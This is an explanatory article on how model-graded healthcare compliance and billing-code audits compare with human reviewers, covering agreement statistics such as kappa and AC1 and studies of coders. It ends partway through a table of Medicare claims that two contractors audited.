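# How reliable are model-graded compliance audits compared with human reviewers?

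## What compliance auditors do and how their agreement is measured

A health care compliance audit checks a medical record or an insurance claim against written rules. The reviewer may find that the record complies, that it does not, or that the claim carries the wrong code. Insurers use audits to recover improper payments, and hospitals use them to catch mistakes before an insurer does. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance program for older and disabled people, draws a random sample of about 37,500 claims in a typical year and requests the medical records behind them. According to CMS's *Improper Payment Measurement in the Medicare Fee-for-Service (FFS) Program*, nurses, doctors and certified coders then decide whether Medicare handled each claim correctly. If it did not, Medicare's contractors recover the overpayment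 or pay the provider the shortfall, and the provider can appeal.

Language models now do some of this reading. The usual argument for using them is that they agree with human reviewers, often on about 90% of charts. The strength of this argument depends on how often human reviewers agree with one another and on how agreement is calculated, which can make the same 90% look excellent or poor.

### What auditors look for

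Some audits check whether a patient received a required treatment and whether the chart records it. American hospitals, for example, report to CMS on SEP-1, a 63-step measure of care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One component is an infusion of 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) explain in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor may give less if the notes justify it, for instance by heart failure. Two patients can therefore get the same reduced dose but opposite findings because of one sentence in the notes. Abstraction means turning free text like this into the fixed data items that a measure requires.

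Other audits compare the chart with the billing code. CMS gives the example of a provider who billed an office visit under code 99214 when the notes met the requirements only for the lower-level code 99213. This is incorrect coding even though the visit took place and the patient may have had excellent care.

Then there is medical necessity. In CMS's example a provider billed for a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, but the patient was already completely independent, so nobody could reasonably expect an intensive programme to help her. The paperwork in such a case may be immaculate, and the reviewer has to make a clinical judgement about who benefits from what. (Medicare's term for a review in which a licensed medical professional evaluates the record is "complex review".)

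Many failures are more mundane than these. For example, a laboratory bills for a blood count and sends in the results, but nobody can produce the doctor's order, so the claim fails for insufficient documentation. CMS notes that an improper payment is not necessarily fraud. A "violation" in audit statistics often means a missing document, and two careful reviewers can disagree about it simply because one of them found the document on another page.

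### How a model grader works

A model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model that receives a record and a rule and returns a finding. Most are general-purpose models with a carefully written prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used such graders, mostly to score the output of other AI systems. Of these studies, 132 used prompt-writing techniques, but only ten trained the grader further on graded examples, and only six had it look up guidelines or other reference material.

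*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step how a grader for medical bills works. The system starts with the treatment date, the free-text note and the list of claimed codes. Software without a language model finds the fee catalogue in force on that date and runs the checks that don't require reading the note: whether each code exists, whether the claimed quantity exceeds the maximum, and whether any two codes exclude each other.

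The language model handles the part that requires reading. For each claimed item, its prompt contains the note, the code and quantity, the code's official wording, and a list of facts the note must document. In one test case, the bill claims a venous blood draw, but the note records that an injection was given into a muscle and that no blood was drawn from a vein. The model must decide whether the note supports the item, contradicts it, or lacks a required fact. Under the prompt's instructions, the absence of a contradiction does not count as support. Along with its verdict, the model returns a short explanation, any missing facts and, for support or contradiction, a word-for-word quotation from the note.

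The software then searches the note for that quotation. If the quotation is missing, the software overrides the model's verdict and marks the item as one it cannot decide. The system combines the findings on single items into one finding for the whole bill, using a fixed order of precedence. It stores every step, including the model's original verdict, so a person can trace the result.

Across four models and two versions of the set-up, this safeguard overrode 21 verdicts, 19 of which had been correct. It also checks only that the quoted words appear in the note, not whether they are relevant to the claim, so even a single matching letter would pass. Hölter and colleagues tested it on 36 short invented cases that they had drafted with a language model, so the results illustrate how the method works but are weak evidence about real charts.

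Other systems add repeated runs and human review. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a sepsis grader that was later used in a hospital trial. In the trial, the model ran three times, the system used the majority finding, and experienced reviewers examined each case before a final decision. Repeating the runs can remove random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

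### The statistics

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same finding. Its weakness is that some agreement happens by chance. Two reviewers who decided by coin toss would agree on about half the cases. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also object that it does not measure how far apart two different findings are.

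Cohen's kappa subtracts the free part:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each reviewer failed charts at their usual rate but chose which ones to fail at random. If one reviewer fails a share p₁ of charts and the other fails p₂, then Pe = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

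Weighted kappa is used for findings that have an order, such as compliant, partly compliant and non-compliant. It gives partial credit for near misses in both Po and Pe. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, a 2026 study of cancer treatment decisions, uses the common linear weights, which give findings i and j on a scale of k steps a credit of 1 − |i − j|/(k − 1). On a three-step scale, neighbouring findings count as half an agreement. Quadratic weights, the other usual choice, would count them as three quarters, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study reports its weights.

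Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different Pe. With two possible findings it is

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of charts that the two reviewers fail. This quantity can never exceed one half, and it shrinks as failures become rare, whereas kappa's Pe grows towards 1. AC2 is the weighted version.

The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores and compares the variation between records with the variation between reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, works with any number of reviewers and any type of scale, and can be calculated when some findings are missing. Many studies report an ordinary correlation coefficient, which does not measure agreement. If one auditor scores every chart ten points below another, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

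Unlike measures of agreement, sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard, which is an answer the study treats as correct, such as the consensus of an expert panel. If non-compliance is the positive finding, sensitivity is the share of truly non-compliant charts that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of truly compliant charts that it passes.

### What rare violations do to the figures

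Suppose reviewers A and B each audit the same 100 charts, from a batch where violations are common. They agree on 90 charts, failing 45 and passing 45. They disagree on the other ten, each failing five that the other passes. Agreement is 90%. Each reviewer fails half the charts, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

In another batch, violations are rare. Both reviewers fail two charts, both pass 88, and each again fails five that the other passes. Agreement is still 90%, but each reviewer now fails only seven charts, so Pe is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, and kappa drops to 0.03/0.13, or 0.23. Under AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.13, which gives a coefficient of 0.89.

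It is worth adding a batch in which B does no work. A fails seven charts and B passes all 100 unread.

| Batch | Both fail | Both pass | Only A fails | Only B fails | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | B's sensitivity, taking A as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common violations | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Rare violations | 2 | 88 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 | 29% |
| B passes everything | 0 | 93 | 7 | 0 | 93% | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

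Percent agreement shows how many findings would change if another reviewer took over, which is ten in a hundred in both batches where B reads the charts. Kappa is more relevant to an audit because it better reflects whether reviewers agree on violations. In the rare-violation batch, at least one reviewer failed 12 charts, but both failed only two of them, which is a poor basis for demanding repayment. AC1 correctly indicates that overall agreement is high and would be high under most assumptions about guessing, but it is higher for the reviewer who passed every chart unread than for B, who read them. The reviewer who read nothing has a sensitivity of zero, though this measure is useful only if A's findings are reliable enough to serve as the standard. Specificity would not reveal the problem, because it is 95% for B in the rare-violation batch and 100% for the reviewer who read nothing.

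Researchers mostly treat such low kappas as a defect of kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether individuals or communities had been randomised. Nearly all the trials had randomised individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. (AC1 cannot exceed the agreement it is calculated from, so the 84% must be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed; pairwise agreement works out at 89%.) They suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. That seems wrong to me for compliance audits, because AC1 gives a high score to a reviewer who never finds anything.

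 For compliance audits that is the wrong lesson, given how well AC1 treats a reviewer who never finds anything.

Liddy, Wiens and Hogg (2011), in *Methods to Achieve High Interrater Reliability in Data Collection*, had auditors re-abstract 132 primary care charts on 38 items. Overall agreement was 94.3% and kappa was 0.91. But three items, including whether anyone had measured the patient's waist, had a kappa of exactly zero despite 95% to 99% agreement. Liddy and colleagues call the zeros an artefact of rarity and rely on percent agreement instead. On the waist item, however, 95.5% agreement means six disagreements, and kappa can then be zero only if the two auditors never both found a measurement in the same chart. The data therefore contain no evidence that they could agree when a measurement was present.

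The same pattern appears with model graders. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, one model grader's kappa against human annotators was 0.85 for file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two types of violation that almost never occurred. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts (both fail, both pass, and the two kinds of disagreement), so that readers can calculate any of these statistics themselves.

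Studies often describe kappa values in words, usually on a scale from Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists the scale as poor for zero or below, slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. The labels also do not carry over to other statistics. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same set of psychiatric diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply the labels to AC1 at all.

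### Reliability, validity and the human baseline

All the agreement statistics measure reliability, which is whether another reviewer would reach the same finding. Reviewers can agree on a finding and still be wrong if they share a misreading of the rule, so agreement doesn't establish validity, or whether the finding is right.

Model graders can be very reliable in this sense. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three models with three human examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa was 0.71 among the models and 0.47 among the examiners. Most of the gap came from three contested answers; on the other twelve, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the humans. The models may be steadier graders, or they may have failed to detect that three of the answers were hard to grade, and agreement figures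 cannot show which explanation is correct.

A model's agreement with human reviewers means little unless we also know how well qualified reviewers agree with one another on the same task. A kappa of 0.55 is poor if experts reach 0.90, but about as good as experts manage if they reach only 0.50. Li and colleagues found that model graders agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time in 13 healthcare studies, with kappas of 0.59 to 0.88 in ten. Those ranges cannot show whether the graders did any worse than a second expert would have.

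Some studies do supply the comparison. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a model judged whether chatbot responses broke a given rule, kappa was 0.71 between model and humans and 0.76 between humans. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) took the average human–human kappa on its task, 0.80, as the bar for calling a model grader human-level, and put 27 of 54 models in its top tier. The baseline can also be so high that it leaves the model no excuse: nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an intraclass correlation of 0.996, so variation among the humans could hardly explain a large disagreement with the model. (That figure describes the average of all nine, which is always steadier than one person's scores.)

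Agreement between a single pair of reviewers is an unreliable baseline because it can vary from pair to pair. In *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit*, three auditors checked chiropractic records, and kappa on the objective items was 0.72 for one pair and 0.50 for another.

A model can also agree with humans more than they agree with each other. *AlphaDiana* (2026) had people and a model label the errors of AI agents. The model's average kappa with two annotators was 0.54, compared with 0.47 between the annotators, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. This can happen because reviewers make mistakes. If two reviewers are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no finding and err independently, they agree with each other on about 75% of charts, while a grader that is always right agrees with each of them on 85%. Agreement also depends on which human the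 model is compared with. The same model agreed with one annotator on 84.5% of labels and with the other on 91.5%. Li and colleagues report a larger difference based on how agreement was defined. Their grader's agreement was 83% when it had to match at least one expert and 51% when it had to match the majority.

Agreement with one fallible reviewer can understate a model's accuracy. Suppose 10 of 100 charts are non-compliant, and a competent reviewer catches eight of them but wrongly fails four of the 90 compliant ones. A model that made no mistakes would agree with this reviewer on 94 charts. An analyst who treated the reviewer's findings as the truth would calculate the model's sensitivity as 67% instead of 100%, because the model flagged only eight of the reviewer's 12 violations.

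Reference data do contain errors on this scale. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports a recheck of routine cancer-treatment data that had served as the standard for a model, in which about 7.5% of the data did not match the reviewed values. The review article *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a hospital quality-reporting study in which the model and human disagreed ten times, four of them because of errors in the manual review.

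Comparison with a reviewer can also make a model look better than it is. If the model makes the same six mistakes as the reviewer, agreement and measured sensitivity are both 100%, while true sensitivity is 80%. Adjudication, in which another expert decides the cases where two reviewers differ, helps when a perfect model looks bad, but it cannot help here because shared mistakes produce no disagreement. Adding more models to the panel only partly helps, because models' errors can be correlated too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders, and stronger dependence among the most accurate ones.

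*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the algebra for calculating a model's true error rates when the human reviewer's own error rates are known. The method assumes that, for any given true finding, the model's mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. This is a strong assumption for medical charts, because a misleading note can cause both to err.

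## Billing codes: professional coders and language models given the same notes

Billing codes are well suited to measuring the human baseline because researchers can give several coders the same note, and each coder must choose from a fixed list of codes. Most of the American studies concern Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes doctors use to bill for their services. An office visit gets one code for its level, from 99211 to 99215 for established patients or from 99202 to 99205 for new ones, and higher levels pay more. Operations are harder to code because one report may need four or more codes, and a coder can omit one, add one that doesn't belong or confuse two similar ones.

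### Coders who read the same visit notes

In a survey published in 2002, King, Lipsky and Sharp of Northwestern University sent six invented visit notes to 300 certified coding specialists, and 136 replied. The coders who replied had almost 11 years of experience on average. PsychiatryOnline reports that they chose the most common code for a note 58.7% of the time overall, and between 50% and 70% of the time on individual notes.

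Two of these coders picked at random would agree on between 39% and 53% of notes, depending on how the minority answers were spread. This is lower than 58.7% because they match only if both choose the popular code or both choose the same unpopular one.

Chester Schmidt, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's committee on codes and reimbursements, objected that fewer than half of the coders had replied and that people who answer by post don't all get the same instructions. The low response rate probably makes coders look better than they are, since those who felt unsure of the rules had more reason to throw the survey away. Coders in different offices don't get the same instructions in ordinary work either.

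The same team had already given the exercise to five specialists who taught coding. King, Lipsky and Sharp (2000), in *Current Procedural Terminology Coding*, found that all five agreed on only one of the six notes. On four notes a single specialist dissented, and they split three to two on the remaining note. No two codes for the same note were more than one level apart.

"One in six" is about the harshest possible summary of these 30 answers. Twenty-four of them (80%) match the most common code for their note, and two specialists picked at random would agree 63% of the time. A low agreement rate in a coding study may therefore reflect a strict definition of agreement more than bad coders.

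The specialists' reasons differed more than their codes. Under the rules of the time, the code depended on the patient history, the physical examination and the complexity of the doctor's decisions. All five specialists agreed on the code for only one note, and even there they placed the history at three different levels. Two specialists called the decision-making in that note straightforward, and three called it moderately complex. King and colleagues suspected that experts judge the overall intensity of a visit and pick the code that feels right. If so, matching codes are poor evidence that two auditors applied the rule in the same way, whether both are human or one is a model.

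Family doctors did worse on such notes. *Accuracy of CPT Evaluation and Management Coding by Family Physicians* (King, Sharp and Lipsky, 2001) compared the codes chosen by 205 doctors with the majority code of five experts. The doctors matched the experts' code on 52% of notes for established patients and 17% of notes for new ones. They nearly always coded new patients too high. The notes were invented and no one would be paid for the visits, so a wish for more money is an unlikely explanation.

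Agreement was also low on real charts. In *Variability in Code Selection Using the 1995 and 1998 HCFA Documentation Guidelines* (2000), Zuber, Rhody and colleagues had a faculty physician, a resident physician and a professional coder each review 1,069 charts from private family practices. All three chose the same level on 31.0% of charts under the 1995 rules and 44.3% under a version proposed in 1998. The proposed version had one fewer level of decision-making, which would have raised agreement even if its wording were no clearer.

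The professional coders agreed with the practice's billed code on 51.7% of visits, the faculty physicians on 40.7% and the residents on 39.6%. Yet more than 90% of charts were judged to adequately support the most common code, 99213, probably because a note that would justify a higher level also supports a lower one. An auditor who only checks whether the note supports the bill will report far fewer errors than one who codes the visit from scratch.

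Some coders may also assign higher billing levels than others overall. Bentley, Wilson and colleagues compared the agencies that coded emergency visits for a Michigan hospital system in 2002. According to *CPT-4 coding inconsistent; templates could help*, a news report on the study, agreement between agencies was poor to fair, and the agencies' overall distributions of levels differed significantly. The hospital system's income from the same patients would therefore have depended partly on which agency coded their visits.

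In several Canadian provinces, emergency doctors choose from only three billing levels. *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment* (Park, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) compared the levels treating doctors chose for 150 visits to a children's hospital in Vancouver with those chosen by an expert auditor who did not know the doctors' choices. The doctors and the auditor agreed on 68.7% of visits, and AC2 was 0.72, which Park and colleagues describe as substantial agreement.

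AC2 is higher than the raw agreement here because its linear weights give partial credit for near misses. That suits the study's purpose of testing whether billing codes could measure doctors' workload. It suits an audit less well, because a visit coded one level too high is still an error. The auditor thought the doctor's level was too low in 27 of the 47 disagreements and too high in the other 20. Poor notes seem to explain few of these disagreements, since the auditor flagged only seven records as badly documented. In two of those seven, the auditor would have matched the doctor's code if the notes had included the missing details.

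### The simpler rules of 2021 and 2023

All the American studies above used rules that no longer apply. *Documenting time for specific tasks*, a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA), explains that the history and examination stopped affecting the level of an office visit in 2021. Doctors now choose the level by either the total time they spent on the patient that day or the complexity of their decision-making. The revision also deleted 99201, the lowest code for new patients, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). In 2023 the CPT panel extended the approach to several other kinds of visit, which AAFP's *Coding for evaluation and management services* describes as a further attempt to reduce paperwork.

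Rating decision-making still takes some judgement. The coder rates the problems the doctor dealt with, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment, each as straightforward, low, moderate or high. The visit gets the highest level that at least two of the three ratings reach, which is the middle rating.

Suppose a doctor sees an established patient with one chronic illness, orders one blood test and adjusts a prescription. Managing a prescription drug counts as moderate risk, and a single test leaves the data rating at the bottom level. If the coder reads the note as describing a stable illness, the problem rating is low, so the middle of the three ratings is low and the code is 99213. If the coder takes a phrase such as "not quite where we want it" to mean that the illness has got worse, the problem rating becomes moderate and the code becomes 99214.

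There is little data on agreement under the new rules. Frank Cohen, a statistician at the consultancy VMG Health, looked at more than 100,000 office-visit reviews done by his clients' own auditors. In ICD10monitor's *How Did the 2021 E&M Guidelines Impact your Coding?*, he gives pass rates of 85.2% in 2019, 84.9% in 2020 and 86.8% in 2021, so the rates barely changed under the new rules.

*Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics* (Gill, Menjivar and colleagues, 2023), a small study from the University of Utah, reports much worse results from 176 visits to five ear, nose and throat clinicians in 2021. The university's billing department changed 60% of the codes in the first three months and 30% after two rounds of feedback by e-mail. It raised the code in 75 of the 76 visits where it made a change. The same department had given a lecture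 and sent the e-mails, so the clinicians learned to code as that department does. A Medicare auditor might not have agreed with the higher codes.

Neither study had two auditors code the same visit independently. The best recent figure comes from *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automated coding system built at the software company Oracle. The team took real visits for which a professional coder had already confirmed or corrected the doctor's code, and had its own expert code 117 of them again. The expert agreed with the professional coder on 52 (44%), which is within the range that the 2002 survey implies for two random coders. This is limited evidence because it rests on one expert, but it shows no sign that the simpler rules have brought coders closer together.

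### Oracle's test of models on visit codes

Oracle's system, ProFees, splits the job into the steps a human coder follows. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first decides what type of visit the note describes. It then rates the problems, data and risk, using three similar visits in its prompt as worked examples. In a separate prompt, it checks each rating against a list of common mistakes. The system runs this process three times and takes the majority rating for each element. Rule-based software then turns the ratings into a code.

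On 99 test visits, the full system's accuracy was 33.7 percentage points above that of a simple prompt to the same model, 4.7 points above the best single prompt, and 36.9 points above an unnamed commercial tool. The paper's conclusion gives the last gap as 30.6 points, apparently because someone subtracted the commercial tool's 3.1-point deficit against the simple prompt instead of adding it. Nassar and colleagues publish only these differences, not the accuracies themselves, so the full system could be right on anywhere from 37% of visits to nearly all of them.

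They call choosing the level of decision-making the most error-prone step. It takes close reading to tell whether a chronic illness is stable or worsening, and whether the doctor only ordered a test or also interpreted it independently.

The remedies corrected different mistakes. Asking the model to reason step by step improved its risk ratings by less than three points over the simple prompt. Adding information from the patient's electronic record improved them by another 17 points, which suggests that the model had often lacked facts missing from the note, such as a prescription. The data ratings gained most from the checking prompt, about 16 points when the model had no worked examples. These ratings require counting tests and documents by category, and the model evidently miscounted on its first attempt.

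The main weakness is the reference standard. The expert who had disagreed with the professional coders on 56% of visits also supplied the correct answers for the test. The same expert helped refine the prompts and wrote or approved the explanations in the worked examples. Some of these examples came from other visits in the test set, though the system never retrieved the visit it was coding. A high score therefore partly reflects that ProFees had learned this expert's habits, which the commercial tool had no chance to learn. Nassar and colleagues did find the same overall trend on the test visits where the expert and the professional coder agreed, though those visits are presumably easier.

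Older machine-learning methods can also handle part of this work. Morey, Winters and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Predict Billing Code Levels of Emergency Department Encounters*, trained a model on notes, orders and patient characteristics at the Mayo Clinic. ACEP Now (2024), a magazine for emergency doctors, reports accuracy of 80% for level 4 visits and 92% for level 5. When the model assigned level 5 only at 95% confidence or higher, it was right 99% of the time but found only 57% of the level 5 visits. A hospital could let such a model code the obvious cases and leave the rest to people, although the difficult notes are the ones on which people disagree.

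### Operations that need several codes

In July 2026 the journal *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* published a comparison of human auditors, three general-purpose models and a specialised tool called ProCode. HCC Buddy, a website for medical coders, describes the design in *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026). The study used 120 reports of plastic and reconstructive operations, divided into three equal groups by number of codes. A panel of two plastic surgeons and two senior billing specialists decided the correct codes for each report. The human auditors came from an outside professional service. ProCode combines a language model with other software, and its makers had trained it on about 55,000 operative reports.

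Each answer counted as correct only if it contained every code in the panel's answer and no others.

| Who or what coded the reports | 1 or 2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All 120 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditors | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
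| ProCode | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

The study uses the all-or-nothing rule because an insurer may deny a claim if one code is missing or superfluous. Under this rule, everyone's scores fall as the number of codes rises. If a coder gets each code right with probability q, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all n codes right is qⁿ. A coder who is right on 90% of codes would therefore get 81% of two-code reports completely right, and 66% of four-code reports.

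The same formula, run backwards, estimates accuracy on individual codes from accuracy on whole reports. The auditors' 40% on three-code reports corresponds to 74% per code. Their 22.5% on the hardest reports corresponds to 69% if each report had exactly four codes, and to more if some had five or six. On the easiest reports, the figure is between 65% and 81%. The auditors may therefore have been almost as accurate per code on hard reports as on easy ones, with most of the drop in their scores due to the larger number of codes. GPT-5 seems to have become somewhat less accurate, falling from 69% per code on the three-code reports to 59% on the hardest. These are rough estimates, since real errors cluster and the formula ignores extra codes.

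The rule explains why the auditors' score of 42.5% is so low, but it can't by itself explain why ProCode scored twice as high, since everyone faced the same rule. HCC Buddy is therefore only partly right to attribute the auditors' low score to the rule rather than a lack of skill. The rule does widen the gap. On four-code reports, per-code accuracies of 69% and 95% become whole-report accuracies of about 23% and 81%.

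Other choices made the task easier than real billing. The study ignored modifiers, the short suffixes coders add to specify details for the insurer, such as which side of the body the surgeon operated on. HCC Buddy considers them the part of surgical coding most likely to trigger a denial. If each method had also got the modifiers right on 80% of reports, ProCode's overall score would have dropped to about 69% and the auditors' to 34%. The study also ignored duplicate codes. A surgeon who corrects four toes may bill the same code four times, but a coder who listed it once would have scored the same as one who listed it four times.

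The auditors and the models coded each report in a single pass. No one corrected the models' codes, and the auditors could not ask the surgeon questions. These limits probably hurt the auditors more, because surgical coders normally ask when a report is unclear.

Six of the paper's eight authors work with the company that makes ProCode, and the test reports came from the company's own data, although the tool had not trained on them. Coding has local conventions, such as when to treat a step as part of the main procedure and when to bill it separately. A tool trained on 55,000 reports from one source would learn these conventions, and if the panel shared them, outside auditors would be marked wrong for following different ones. Suspiciously, ProCode matched the panel on all 40 of the easiest reports, while experienced auditors matched it on 26. The tool may be very good, but finding out would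 require an independent test on another company's reports.

The company announced the study with a $10 million funding round. Fierce Healthcare's *Procode AI secures $10M series A for AI-powered RCM for surgical billing* gives the tool's accuracy as 87.5%, which is inconsistent with the results by group. Plastic Surgery Practice's *Procode Secures $10 Million to Grow AI-Powered Surgical Billing Platform* gives 86.7%, the same figure as HCC Buddy.

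The comparison between the auditors and GPT-5 is more useful than the ProCode results for judging whether a general-purpose model can do an auditor's job, because neither the auditors nor GPT-5 had trained on the company's reports. The auditors got 51 of 120 reports right and GPT-5 got 43. On the hardest group, the auditors got nine right and GPT-5 got five. Differences of this size could be chance, but that is not reassuring, since both got most reports wrong. A better human baseline would be how often each of the four panel members, coding alone, matched the answer the panel later settled on.

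### Missing codes and extra codes in ear surgery

The results of a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) were much more clearly in favour of a model. The study compared the university's own language model with its central coding team on 124 consecutive notes from operations on the ear and nearby nerves. The model was right on 86.3% of notes and the team on 49.2%, judged against a review by a surgeon who did not know who or what had produced the codes. Younan, Jiam and colleagues summarise the comparison in *Large Language Models Outperform Human Coders in Neurotology Operative Note Coding*. The full paper, Younan, Doan and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Improve Operative Note Coding Accuracy and Financial Outcomes*, appeared in *The Laryngoscope*.

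The human coders were doing their normal work, which covers many specialties at high volume, and Younan and colleagues suggest that such teams find it hard to keep up with a technical subspecialty. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a coder who specialised in ear surgery would do. A surgeon judging the codes also knows exactly what happened in the operation, but may be more willing than an insurer to treat each step as separately billable.

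The coders and the model made different kinds of mistakes. All 61 human errors were missing or incorrect codes, while the model sometimes left out codes and sometimes added codes that didn't belong. On average, the human coders' answers were 5.04 relative value units (the measure of work that determines payment) below the surgeon's, and the model's were 0.27 above. With 61 errors in 124 notes, the coders would have been right on 50.8%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.

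An average close to zero is good for a hospital's budget, and Younan and colleagues put the cost of the human errors at about $145,000 a year for five surgeons. It matters less for compliance, because a missing code on one claim does not make up for an unsupported code on another. The insurer can demand repayment for the unsupported code and is unlikely to volunteer payment for the missing one. The model made far fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them may have been unsupported codes. Comparing the model with the humans on compliance would require knowing how many notes in each set contained at least one code that the operation did not support.

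### Newer models, scored code by code

The general models in these studies are a year or more old. The most recent study, *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which date from late 2025. It gave each model 33 publicly available notes on orthopaedic operations three times and kept the codes that appeared in at least two of the three runs. Two surgeons had supplied reference codes for 28 of the notes. Claude scored 65.9%, Gemini 62.1% and GPT 56.8%, and their successors would probably do better.

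These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's codes that were correct with the share of the reference codes it found.

The orthopaedic scores look far better than the 5% to 36% that general models managed in plastic surgery, but most of the improvement could come from the scoring method. *HCPCS/CPT Code Analysis Report* (2025) gives the results for each note, including a carpal tunnel operation with three reference codes. Claude found two of them and got the third wrong, and scored 67%. Gemini gave only one code, which was correct, and scored 50%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both would have scored zero. The orthopaedic notes were also simpler, with fewer than two reference codes per note on average (46 across 28 notes). They had been freely available online, so some may have been in the models' training data.

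The models sometimes gave different codes for the same note when run again. Gemini, the most consistent model but not the most accurate, returned identical codes in all three runs on 24 of the 33 notes, compared with 21 for Claude and 20 for GPT.

Some of the models' errors may be errors in the reference standard. One note describes an ankle broken in three places, which the surgeon repaired with plates and screws. The reference lists two codes, one for each side of the ankle. All three models gave the single code 27822, which covers this type of three-part fracture, in all nine runs and scored zero. Their code fits the description of the injury better than the reference codes do, although their agreement alone would not rule out a shared mistake.

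A bunion operation raises a similar doubt. The reference includes code 28293, and Gemini lost credit for using 28291 instead. One of Gemini's runs included the explanation that CPT had deleted 28293 in 2017 and replaced it. If that is correct, Gemini lost credit for using the current code, while Claude gained it for using one that no insurer would accept. It would also undermine the study's finding that no model produced an invalid code. CPT codes keep changing. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery*, a 2026 review, lists new codes for fusing the sacroiliac joint and for a device that closes a damaged spinal disc, and concludes that a surgeon or certified coder must check a model's codes before use. Other countries have their own catalogues, and Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on German brain-surgery reports in *Large language models for extraction of OPS-codes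 from operative reports*.

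## Medicare claims audited twice by different contractors

At least three times, the US government has hired a second contractor to repeat part of Medicare's own audit. These re-reviews are a better human baseline for compliance work than most coding studies because the reviewers were professionals applying Medicare's rules to claims Medicare had paid.

The Comprehensive Error Rate Testing programme is CMS's yearly audit of a random sample of claims. CMS uses it to estimate Medicare's improper payment rate, according to *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. For each claim, a contractor decides what Medicare should have paid, and the difference between that amount and the actual payment is the error. CMS projects the errors in the sample onto Medicare as a whole and reports the result to Congress. The rate is a share of dollars, so one expensive claim can affect it more than dozens of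 claims for laboratory tests.

AdvanceMed reviewed the claims for fiscal years 2006 and 2008. Three other companies then reviewed some of them again, and the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, reported how the findings compared. The reports give only counts, so the agreement percentages and kappas below are calculated from those counts.

### 852 claims from 2008

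SafeGuard Services re-read 852 claims for care such as doctors' visits, laboratory tests, outpatient hospital treatment and home nursing. (A separate programme covered inpatient hospital stays at the time.) CMS required SafeGuard to follow its coverage rules and manuals and to use the same documents as AdvanceMed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Independent Contractor's Review of Fiscal Intermediary and Carrier Claims* (2009) gives these results:

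| | AdvanceMed found an error | AdvanceMed found no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard found an error | 78 | 116 | 194 |
| SafeGuard found no error | 9 | 649 | 658 |
| Total | 87 | 765 | 852 |

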